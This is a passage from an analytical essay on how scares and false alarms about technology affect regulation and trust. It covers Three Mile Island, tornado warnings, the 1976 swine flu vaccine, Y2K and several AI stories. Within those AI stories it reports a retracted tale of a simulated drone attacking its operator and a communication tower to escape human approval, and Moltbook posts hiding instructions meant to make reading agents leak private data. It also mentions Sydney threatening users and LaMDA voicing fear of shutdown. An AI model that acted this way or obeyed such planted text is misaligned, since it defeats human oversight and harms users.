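The backlash against nuclear regulation probably had other causes, because one driven by financial losses should have peaked in the 1980s, when utilities were writing off unfinished plants. Trump's order contrasts the many reactors approved up to 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, with the few approved since. The Senate passed the ADVANCE Act by 88 votes to 2, and many Democrats supported it because nuclear power emits almost no carbon. Supporters in both parties also worried about Russian and Chinese competition. Above all, electricity demand had begun to grow again after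 about 15 flat years, partly because of data centres for AI.

The decisions to close and later reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island did not depend on how people remembered the 1979 accident. The owner closed the reactor in 2019 because cheap gas had made it unprofitable. In September 2024, the owner announced that it would restart the reactor because Microsoft had agreed to buy the power for 20 years.

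The industry had been making the same proposal for decades, and rising demand for electricity gave it what Kingdon would call a problem to attach to that proposal. The loosening counts as backlash only in a weak sense. Its supporters did object to rules that a scare had helped produce, but they would have had little success without a shortage of electricity.

### The case against technology panics

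Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws a general argument from examples like these. He uses the word "technopanic" for an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. In a 2013 law review article, he argued that such panics lead people to exaggerate threats, which leads governments to restrict a technology before anyone knows what it will do.

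Thierer's argument applies even when a new technology has real risks as well as large benefits. Frightening predictions attract more attention than careful ones, so lawmakers hear mostly about the worst case and write rules to prevent it. If the rules are too loose, people will see the harm and can fix the product, sue its maker or pass a better law. Rules that are too strict are harder to correct because they prevent inventions from being made. No patient knows which drug would have cured them, so nobody campaigns to change the rules. Thierer concludes that governments should usually watch for actual harms and respond to those. Romano makes a similar complaint about laws written in a crisis, but Thierer would apply it before any crisis has happened.

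In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) apply the argument to AI. They grant that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics discuss those threats calmly. They criticize people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and the headline writers who competed to make extinction sound closer. They argue that this rhetoric distracts from AI's other risks and encourages lawmakers to adopt rules that could prevent useful inventions.

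Three Mile Island is some of Thierer's best evidence, because the reforms had a large hidden cost and Congress took 45 years to make a serious effort to reduce it. Alar is much weaker evidence for his case. Growers managed without the chemical, and their heaviest losses came from panic among shoppers, which could have happened under any system of regulation.

Thierer's argument depends on people being able to correct the mistake if waiting to regulate turns out to be wrong. That is reasonable for comic books or cameras, but least reasonable for extinction, the danger that most worries the people he criticises, because nobody could adapt afterwards. Thierer can rightly reply that anyone could demand any rule by imagining a bad enough outcome. The question is then how likely the outcome is, and a list of alarming quotations can't settle that.

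Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' test for a technopanic has a related problem, because it counts calls for sweeping regulation as a warning sign. Anybody who concludes that AI needs strict rules therefore shows a sign of panic, whatever their evidence. Some of the test's other warning signs, such as religious language and references to *The Terminator*, are fair clues to careless writing.

James Lewis makes a blunter case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls the claim that AI threatens human existence "nonsense with no basis in fact" and the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. He points to predictions of famine in the 1960s, which were followed by obesity, and to the claim that the planet, which now has eight billion people, could not support four billion. He thinks exaggerated fear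 produces bad policy, and that turning the many sets of principles for responsible AI into law would stifle economies and hurt poorer people most.

Like the collections of false alarms discussed earlier, a list of failed predictions reflects the choices of whoever compiled it. One of Lewis's examples is also weak. He mocks a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, because COVID-19 killed seven million, which is the count of officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in its first two years alone, so the prediction was closer than he allows. It also correctly warned of a catastrophe that arrived within months.

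Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear war. He accepts that it was a real threat to human existence, and governments made it less dangerous by dismantling weapons. He therefore needs a reason to think that AI is not another exception, and the one he gives is that earlier fears about machines, especially of mass unemployment, did not come true. That is some evidence about jobs but little evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system.

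### When losers fight back

Thierer and Lewis focus on whether scares are exaggerated, while political scientists who study backlash pay more attention to who loses from a policy and whether the losers can organise. Eric Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces backlash to policies that impose losses or go further than people will accept. In her review of the book, Mallory SoRelle (2025) describes three conditions that must coincide. People need a motive, typically the belief that a policy will take something valuable from them. They need the means, such as money, members and skill. They also need an opportunity, and the American system provides many, because a group that loses in Congress can try a court, an agency or a state legislature.

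The apple growers' losses were large and concentrated in a few places, and they already had trade associations and a marketing commission. When the federal courts ruled against them, their allies went to the states. Drone hobbyists were in a much weaker position to campaign after Gatwick. The British government widened the no-fly zone because of sightings that nobody has confirmed, which should have helped opponents, but the hobbyists lost only some airspace and had little money for a campaign.

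A rule can also provoke a backlash when the danger behind it is beyond dispute. In *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, Patashnik (2022) mentions a 1970s federal rule that kept new cars from starting until their occupants had fastened their seat belts. Seat belts save lives, but drivers hated the device, and Congress ended the requirement in 1974, about a year after the first cars with it went on sale.

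Patashnik also finds that backlashes are rarely spontaneous or wholly manufactured. That fits Alar better than Stauber's account of a public relations triumph, because the growers were angry before anyone used their anger in a publicity campaign. A backlash also does not always reverse the policy that provoked it, and the growers never regained the use of Alar.

SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition of backlash may be too broad. If it includes every group that resists a loss, it covers most of ordinary politics. She suggests keeping the word for cases where people feel their standing in society is threatened. By her definition, the growers' campaign might be plain lobbying, though some of the anger behind it came from growers who had thought of themselves as producing wholesome food and then saw it on television under a skull.

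This research is a limited guide to scare stories. Patashnik charted how common backlash is by coding 1,932 *New York Times* articles that used the word, so his figures depend on what journalists chose to call a backlash. His case studies cover policies such as health care, trade and gun control, but they can't show that the truth of a story makes no difference, because they don't compare true warnings with false ones that burdened the same people to the same degree.

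Exaggeration probably makes some difference, but it seems to affect how easily opponents of regulation win allies more than whether they fight. If the Alar story had been accurate, apple growers would still have lost millions and wanted revenge, but editors would have been slower to print the word "hoax" and state legislators might have been warier of punishing critics. Strict rules on advanced AI would put most of their direct costs on a handful of very rich companies and spread the benefits over everyone else, so those companies would have the motive and the means to resist even if every story behind the rules were true.

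## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

People who cite Alar to dismiss a new warning about chemicals are relying on the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. Many emergency managers assume this effect exists. Researchers have looked for it mainly among people who face tornadoes and hurricanes, and their results conflict.

A weaker response to a later warning can be reasonable, because someone who has been wrong before may deserve less trust. How much less depends on why the earlier warning was wrong and how burdensome it would be to act.

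### When a warning is worth acting on

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avoid. Suppose a town can salt its roads for $1,000 a night and will lose $5,000 if they freeze without salt. Salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze is above 20%. Over four nights with a 25% chance each, the town spends $4,000 on salt and avoids an expected loss of $5,000, so it saves money on average even though the salt is wasted three nights out of four.

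The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by a harmful event. On those four nights it would be 75%, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the warnings were bad.

Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, makes the same point about larger dangers on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She writes that if losing the flock would be 100 times worse than turning out to defend it, stopping one attack is worth up to 99 false alarms. She thinks people now treat even one warning that doesn't come true as shameful, so those who see a real but unlikely danger are afraid to mention it.

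Her calculation assumes that the villagers still come running at the hundredth alarm. If each false alarm leads a few more of them to stay home, the harm it does includes the sheep they later fail to save. And if the villagers can save only half the flock when they do come, an attack has to be twice as likely to make coming worthwhile.

People often ignore good warnings even when no false alarm has misled them before. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, points out that taking a precaution means accepting a certain loss to avoid a possible one, and that people facing a choice between losses tend to gamble. In September 2008, 40% of the residents told to evacuate before Hurricane Ike stayed, although officials had warned of "certain death". A poor response to a warning is therefore not enough to show that earlier false alarms made people ignore it.

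### What one false alarm should do to trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far trust ought to fall after a false alarm. For example, a little-known campaign group might be either careful, with half its warnings coming true, or careless, with only one in ten coming true. If the two possibilities seem equally likely at first, the chance that its next warning is right is 30%, halfway between 50% and 10%.

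A group that issues warnings may be careful, and wrong 50% of the time, or careless, and wrong 90% of the time. If the two are equally likely at first and the group issues a warning but nothing happens, the probability that it is careful falls from 50% to about 36%. The probability that its next warning is right falls from 30% to about 24%.

Now suppose that 90% of careful groups ask an outsider to check their evidence, and only 20% of careless ones do. Finding out whether the group had done this before its false alarm would change our estimate of how careful it is more than the false alarm did.

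| What people know about the group | Chance that its next warning is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One false alarm | 24% |
| Two false alarms | 19% |
| One false alarm, after an outside check | 39% |
| One false alarm, with no outside check | 13% |

If an investigation finds that a group's false alarm was bad luck, people can end up trusting the group more than they did before the warning. Without an investigation, a town that salts its roads when the risk reaches 20% should still listen after one false alarm but stop after two. Someone whose possible loss is 100 times the cost of acting should keep listening after any number of false alarms, because even a careless group is right one time in ten. Two people can therefore reasonably respond differently to the same warning, even if they remember the same false alarms.

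Lying is different from raising an honest false alarm. Grace notes that the boy in the fable lied repeatedly, whereas people now use "crying wolf" for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine. An honest but jumpy lookout still gives the villagers some information. A liar's shouts are unrelated to whether there is a wolf, so hearing another one should not change the villagers' estimate of the danger.

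It helps to be able to tell a careless warning from a careful one before the outcome is known. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur used 30 to 50 years of hindsight to examine warnings about the health effects of technologies such as nuclear weapons testing and birth control pills. He looked for features, visible from the start of a controversy, that best separated the true warnings from the false. He considered who first raised the alarm, what biases its main sponsors had and how the media covered it.

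Outcomes are especially unhelpful for judging forecasters when the danger is unlikely. Suppose one forecaster's warnings come true once in 100 times and another's once in 1,000. If a listener didn't know which forecaster they were hearing, it would take about 77 warnings in a row that didn't come true to double the odds that it was the less accurate one. Grace proposes collecting long records of what people and movements have predicted, and scoring them. This should work for people who also make many ordinary predictions, but it would be much less useful for judging someone who only warns of human extinction.

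### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz published some of the earliest experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they would receive an intense electric shock at a set time, let them watch the clock, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, their heart rates and skin conductivity indicated less fear. Their fear fell more if the cancelled threat had seemed very likely, and if the new threat resembled it. Telling the volunteers why he had cancelled the shock did not restore his credibility.

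PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from a research centre at University College London, gives a more favourable view of explanations. It advises agencies that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually be no less responsive to the next warning. This may be compatible with Breznitz's finding. Evidence of a sound procedure helps people tell a careful source from a careless one, but an explanation that any source could offer does not. Breznitz also measured mainly fear, and people can take cover without feeling afraid.

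*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested decisions instead. Its 354 participants, all psychology students, acted as a road maintenance company with the same costs as the town above, which were $1,000 to salt the roads and a $5,000 penalty if unsalted roads froze. The forecasts came from historical records for two cities in Washington State, and some students also received advice on whether to salt.

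*Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (PR Newswire, 2015) reports a study in which students received forecasts and advice on when to salt roads. With a normal level of false alarms, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were unnecessary. When the researchers raised this to 38 of 56 (68%), students trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate.

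The students were wrong to listen less, because even at the higher false-alarm level a freeze followed 32% of the recommendations, and salting was worthwhile at 20%. However, the students with more false alarms also received 11 more recommendations in total, so some of them may have been reacting to the repeated demands on their budget. The most practical result was that adding the probability of a freeze to the forecast improved compliance more than reducing the number of false alarms did.

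### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The share varies by area, so researchers can compare places where people have heard more false alarms with places where they have heard fewer.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared local false alarm ratios with deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for each tornado's strength and how much notice people had, Simmons and Sutter found that an increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, went with 12–29% more expected deaths and 14–32% more injuries. But they had no records of how people responded to warnings, so they inferred from the casualties that fewer had taken cover.

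For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) completed 804 telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, calling households within weeks of 17 weather events. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. They estimated that the odds of taking any action were about 18% lower for each additional ten percentage points in the ratio. The odds of taking shelter dropped more steeply.

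Yet the residents had little idea of the ratio. Asked to rate how often false alarms happened in their area from one to ten, 65% chose one or two, although more than half of the warnings in most of these places had been false. People who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act than anyone else. It is hard to see how a ratio that people haven't noticed could change what they do, unless a few wasted trips to the basement affect them even if they don't keep count. The ratio might also reflect some other difference between the counties, and with interviews from only 17 places, any such difference could have produced the pattern. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

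Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four online surveys from the summer of 2016. They analysed answers from about 4,050 people in 12 southeastern states, who guessed on average that 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms. The real figure was about 87%. Neither the real false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings their county had received predicted whether people reported taking action after a warning. The estimates are precise enough that an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found is unlikely.

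In these surveys, people who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to take action, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice the false ones and act on the others. Evidently, people can trust warnings less without ignoring them. When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them, 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings. But 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, and 55% that they would look for more information first.

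The surveys may disagree because they measured different things in different places, but their differences don't settle which result is right. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent event, usually a real tornado, while Lim and colleagues relied on what members of an online panel remembered. About 30% of the people in the 2016 surveys lived in counties where every tornado warning of the past five years had been false, so there was less variation to study. Telephone interviewers reached only landlines, and their sample had too many older people.

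Research on other hazards is also inconclusive. When two hurricanes threatened North Carolina in 1996, residents were about as willing to evacuate for the second as for the first. But in Carnation, Washington, where a flood alarm has repeatedly sounded by mistake, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. By then his neighbours had heard the same alarm, from the same source, sound falsely several times in a row, so doubting it would also be consistent with Bayes' rule.

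This evidence best fits a modest cry-wolf effect that varies from place to place. Tornado warnings are wrong three times out of four, and hardly anyone would still respond to them if people reacted like the villagers in the fable.

According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, American forecasters now need stronger evidence before they issue a tornado warning. As a result, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that this trade-off gains little, because false alarms and lost warning time had about the same effect on casualties.

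### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

The best-known false alarm in American public health began in February 1976, when an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a new swine flu virus. The virus resembled the one scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and tests showed it had infected more than 200 soldiers at the base. David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, warned in a memo of "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American.

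Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government responsible for injury claims. Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population, had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the programme. No pandemic had arrived, and some recipients had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

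Even a low probability of a repeat of 1918 could justify making a vaccine, because the vaccine's cost was small by comparison. But Sencer's memo gave no probability, so the people above him could not weigh the risk against the cost. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the next health secretary in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), also criticised the government for deciding at the same time to make the vaccine and to give it to everybody. It could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread.

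Sencer lost his job over the programme in early 1977, and "swine flu" became a stock example of government overreaction. But the government kept promoting vaccines. In 1977, within months of the failure, the new administration began a national campaign for childhood vaccination. The share of Americans aged 65 and over who had a yearly flu vaccination rose from about a third in 1989 to two thirds in 1999, helped by free coverage under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

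When another new flu virus of swine origin spread in 2009, officials acted on the warning. They ordered a vaccine early, decided separately whether to use it, and watched closely for Guillain–Barré syndrome. About 27% of Americans were vaccinated against it, slightly more than in 1976. The comparison is rough because in 2009, unlike in 1976, the virus was spreading and people could see others falling ill.

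Some people surely refused later vaccines because of the 1976 vaccination programme, but its effect on public trust is hard to isolate because trust in the federal government was already low after Vietnam and Watergate. The programme more visibly changed how officials made decisions, as they learned to keep the option of backing out in case the next alarm proved false.

### The year 2000 bug

In one version of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the boy really does see a wolf, but the villagers' noise scares it off before they arrive, so they conclude that he made it up. Something similar may have happened with the year 2000 computer bug.

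Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year. On 1 January 2000 they might treat "00" as 1900 and get every date calculation wrong. Programmers spent years finding and changing the affected code, and estimates of the worldwide cost run to hundreds of billions of dollars. An international centre set up with United Nations support shared information about repairs. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the new year in case a fault in either country's warning systems looked like a missile attack.

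January 1, 2000 was quiet, and many people decided that the danger from the Y2K bug had been imaginary. A few systems did fail despite the repairs. The United States lost information from some of its spy satellites for several days. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months and gave about 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

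We would expect a quiet new year whether the Y2K bug was serious and programmers had fixed it or the bug had never mattered. By Bayes' rule, evidence that fits two explanations equally well doesn't favour either, so the people who mocked the programmers on 2 January had learned almost nothing about whether the bug had been serious.

Comparing places that prepared more for Y2K with places that prepared less is a better test. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that made few preparations also had few serious problems. This is good evidence that some of the money was wasted. It is weaker evidence about banks and power companies in the most computerised countries, because many of the places that prepared less also relied less on old software. They could also install repaired versions that others had paid for, and fix small faults as they appeared. Most likely,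 the central repairs were necessary, and many companies also paid to check equipment that would have been fine.

It is hard to name a later warning that lawmakers rejected because of the year 2000 (Y2K) bug. People now bring it up mainly as a comparison, and journalists have asked whether fear of AI is the next Y2K. Critics can always call the warning behind a successful safety rule a false alarm, because the rule prevents the accidents that would have shown why people needed it.

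### What a correction leaves behind

Psychologists have separately studied how false claims influence people after someone corrects them. This research is relevant because a scare story can affect people's views of a technology as well as their trust in whoever told it.

In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint when they had to explain the thick smoke. This is continued influence, in which a false claim keeps affecting people's judgments after they have accepted its correction. The effect was weaker when the correction supplied another cause, such as arson, because a bare denial leaves a gap in the story that readers tend to fill with what they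 heard first.

Emily Thorson found a similar effect on people's feelings in her 2016 paper on "belief echoes". She showed people a damaging claim about a politician and corrected it immediately. They accepted the correction but still thought worse of the politician than people who had never seen the claim. Similarly, someone who knows that the Air Force drone never attacked its operator might still feel uneasy about armed drones.

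Corrections usually remove most of a false claim's effect, but not quite all of it. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in a 2020 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. The effect that remained after correction was a correlation of 0.05, barely large enough to distinguish from chance. Corrections worked better if they came from the source of the false claim. They worked less well if people had heard the claim many times, if the claim came from a credible source, or if the correction arrived late. A scare story has all three disadvantages if an official tells it and thousands of people share it before anybody checks it.

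Corrections can also make people doubt things that are true. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage about misinformation in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in false statements, but also in true ones. If this happens outside experiments, exposing a scare story could make people less likely to believe the next accurate warning, even if it comes from someone who had nothing to do with the story.

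These findings have opposite implications for regulation. Unease left over from a false story might help a rule that the story prompted, since voters go on disliking the technology, but general scepticism would hurt the next proposal. The same person could support an old restriction on drones while dismissing a new report about them.

False predictions can also change how people see the hazard itself. Iben Browning, a self-taught climatologist, predicted a major earthquake in the central United States for December 1990. Scientists said his forecast had no value, and the earthquake did not come. Erwin Atwood and Ann Marie Major found that people afterwards thought about earthquakes less and considered them less of a threat, although the failed forecast was only evidence that Browning could not predict earthquakes, and the region's risk had not changed.

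### The Lemoine effect

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Lemoine had been testing the system for offensive output, and some of its replies described a deep fear of being switched off. Google said its specialists had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claim, which many AI researchers ridiculed. The company put him on leave and dismissed him in July. The conversations were real, so if LaMDA felt nothing, as most experts believed, the story was overstated rather than invented.

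Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, describe a general pattern in *The Lemoine Effect*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early. Other people correctly dismiss it because the technology can't yet do what that person fears. Once the technology has improved, the subject is hard to raise again because society has learned not to take it seriously.

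The early steps of the argument are plausible. When thousands of people watch the same technology, the person with the lowest threshold for raising an alarm will usually speak first, and will usually be premature. Yudkowsky and Soares say this of all alarms, but Willis Ware's 1967 warnings about networked computers were early and nobody later had to retract them.

The last step depends on false alarms making people discount later warnings. That would be a mistake in reasoning, because Lemoine's error about LaMDA is evidence of his judgment and tells us very little about a much more capable system built years later. But people do make this kind of mistake. Breznitz found that a cancelled threat weakened the response to a similar one, and Browning's failed prediction made people less worried about earthquakes in general. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology columnist, has said that people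 are starting to discount AI safety advocates' predictions because new systems keep arriving and the world hasn't ended.

The evidence suggests that false alarms weaken the response to later warnings but don't stop people from raising the subject again. Americans still act on tornado warnings, and health officials responded to the 2009 flu despite the false alarm in 1976. AI consciousness also fits the theory poorly. Yudkowsky and Soares quote 2025 instructions in which Anthropic and OpenAI told their models to treat the question as open or as a matter of debate. They see this as companies suppressing an uncomfortable output. But the instructions also show that three years after the ridicule, two leading companies were unwilling to have their models simply deny being conscious. By then, Anthropic had started a research programme on the welfare of its models.

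Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* gives a different reason to expect early incidents to have little effect. He says a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation, because a warning shot is by definition an incident in which nothing terrible happened. If it had done serious harm, people would call it a disaster. Anybody who wants reassurance can therefore point to the lack of serious harm. He compares early attempts by AI systems to manipulate people to a small child's threat to kill somebody, which adults find funny because the child can't do it.

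Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that produced threats against users in 2023. Microsoft adjusted the system, and people turned the threats into songs and memes. Gwern argues that people then found similar incidents harder to take seriously, even though the adjustments had not fixed the underlying problem. Engineers call a similar process the normalisation of deviance. A fault appears several times without causing an accident, so staff stop treating it as a fault.

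Gwern argues that an accurate report of a real incident can lose its force because the harm was small. Unlike the Lemoine effect, this does not require anybody to have been wrong. The tornado interviews give him some support. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some of the second group suspected forecasters of lying. Evidently, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same non-event about whoever gave the warning.

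But their definitions did not predict whether they took cover. A tornado warning comes with a standard instruction, which people can follow whatever they think of forecasters. No such instruction exists for a chatbot that threatens its users, so how people interpret the incident probably matters more. Gwern goes too far when he concludes that there will be no warning shots, since regulators and power companies treated the accident at Three Mile Island as one.

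Almost none of this research concerns legislators. The cry-wolf effect should be weaker for them, because someone who hears a siren has minutes to decide and knows little beyond the warning itself, while a committee member has months, a staff and expert witnesses. The committee member can judge a new claim on its evidence and rely less on the reputation of whoever made it. But a politician who champions a false story may see it in an opponent's advertisements, whereas a resident who shelters for nothing loses only half an hour. Lobbyists will also remind the committee of old mistakes, as Alar's defenders did.

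The closest evidence about officials suggests that a false alarm can make them less willing to pass on the next warning. Before Hurricane Alicia, which killed 21 people, reached the Texas coast in August 1983, some officials decided not to recommend an evacuation. An evacuation they had ordered for an earlier storm had proved unnecessary, and they worried that people would accuse them of being wrong again.

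## False and overstated AI stories: their effect on laws and opinion

At least four widely shared AI stories between 2017 and 2026 proved false or badly overstated, and none appears to have led to a hearing, a bill or a rule. The only evidence that they had no such effect is that later accounts of the stories don't mention one. Technology reporters could have missed a senator bringing up a rogue drone at a hearing on another subject, but they would have been less likely to miss a law or a hearing called because of the story.

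### Facebook's chatbots

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. The bots gained nothing by sticking to English, so they drifted into a shorthand. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant one bot would take three items and leave the rest. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the set-up to keep the bots using English.

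On 31 July newspapers reported this as an emergency shutdown. The *Independent* wrote that the bots had seemed to chat in a language "only they understood", in an article that Kirkpatrick (2017) reposted as *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down*. The *Sun* asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Register mocked these reports the next day in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). By 3 August one of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, had explained that his team had reprogrammed the bots rather than shut them down, as Sneha reported in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI* (2017).

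The shorthand was real and the researchers did stop it, so the story was overstated rather than false. The newspapers had added fear as the motive. According to eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, nobody at Facebook had acted out of fear, and a spokesperson said the private language "wasn't what they set out to investigate". The article also highlighted that people who bargained with the bots could not tell they were dealing with software, a result that might have interested a regulator more.

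The first corrections came within a day, but the story persisted. Kahn retold it more than eight years later because people were making a similar mistake about a new set of bots. He mentions no official response to the 2017 reports.

### Hamilton's drone

Colonel Hamilton was the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, so people had good reason to believe his story about the drone. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* quotes his account at length. In the supposed simulation, the drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human had to approve each attack. When the operator refused, the drone attacked the operator for keeping it from earning points. Hamilton said his team then trained the drone not to attack the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

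Hamilton spoke at a conference on 23–24 May 2023. The story spread widely later, when people posted extracts from the organisers' summary on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report 'Anecdotal'*. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokeswoman, denied that the service had run any such simulation. Her denial did not fully settle the matter because headquarters might not have known about an obscure test at a base in Florida, as The War Zone pointed out. Hamilton settled it himself on 2 June, nine days after the conference ended. Three days later, *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* (Tuquero, 2023) rated the claim false.

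The man who told the story withdrew it publicly and quickly, which is close to an ideal correction. It still came too late for the people who had already shared it. An Instagram video repeating the claim as fact went up on the day he withdrew it.

None of these three articles mentions a reaction from lawmakers, though all of them appeared within days of the correction. Any later effect would be hard to isolate, because industry leaders had just signed a letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which gave politicians another reason to worry that week. The story also exposed no obvious gap in the rules, since American policy already called for a human to take part in decisions to use lethal force, according to The War Zone.

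### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, which are programs that can carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Only agents are supposed to post, while people can only read. The site became famous at the end of January 2026, when some posts seemed to show agents asking for encrypted channels that humans could not read. One science website said the network threatened a "total purge" of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the moment when machines are supposed to advance beyond human control.

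A researcher traced the most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private channels. Two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and a third showed a post that never existed. These findings discredit the best-known evidence for a conspiracy, but they are weak evidence about the rest of the site because people share unusual screenshots. Kahn gives no overall figure for how many posts people wrote or prompted. Batra told him it wasn't clear how much people had prompted any particular post.

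Even a post that an agent wrote without prompting is not necessarily evidence of a plot. The models behind the agents were trained on vast amounts of human writing, including science fiction about rebellious robots and presumably news coverage of the Facebook chatbots. Batra called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". Once one agent had posted about robot consciousness, other agents read the post before replying and produced more of the same.

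Moltbook did have a serious, though less dramatic, security problem. Its agents could use software on their owners' computers, and one analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions meant to make any agent that read them do something harmful, such as leak private data. The security firm Wiz also found an unprotected database with 1.5 million access keys for online services and 35,000 email addresses. A lawmaker who looked into the robot rebellion story and found a marketing stunt might well have stopped before learning about the database.

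Kahn's correction appeared on 3 February, about a week after the alarm began. He reports no response from any legislature or regulator, though they had little time to respond. He also thinks the fear may yet come true in a different form. Agents that learn by trial and error have developed private signals in several experiments, and he expects that future agents trained more heavily this way could do the same.

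### Runaway robots and a Chinese ship

In September 2026, videos spread of a white humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown running through city streets with police behind it. A caption posted on 13 September said "This isn't staged", but the video was AI-generated. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) exposed the trend nine days later, pointing out misspelled street signs and a shop called "Policeice".

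These videos are the most fabricated of the four stories, and perhaps the least persuasive. In one, the robot overturns a popcorn cart, scores a goal and falls into a flower seller's bicycle cart. Some people who posted the videos had added the hashtag #AIVideo. Many viewers must have taken the videos as comedy, so a high view count would not show that many people were frightened. The fact-check mentions no reaction from officials.

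A more serious story appeared the same month, in which a false claim did reach officials. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the claim circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. It came from a report that someone had used AI to help produce, and it said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Raw Story's summary of CNN's account, *'Truly alarming'* (2026), planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. One source told CNN that the report had "almost started a war".

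If CNN's sources are right, the scare story is true and the story about the ship was false. The officers who prepared to act on the ship story were not worried about AI, because they thought they were dealing with nuclear smuggling.

The account rests on unnamed sources. Two weeks later, Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026) still described it as not independently verified, but its headline moved the incident from spring to September and added the claim that it nearly started a world war. An accurate story can become overstated in this way. The facts about the ship may hold up, but anyone who wants to dismiss them can now point to the wrong date.

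Raw Story quotes alarmed journalists and a retired naval intelligence officer but no lawmaker. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made the most explicit attempt to use the story in a policy argument. In the *Guardian*, they cited it as evidence that policymakers worry too much about hypothetical superintelligence and too little about unreliable software in dangerous places.

### Why so little followed

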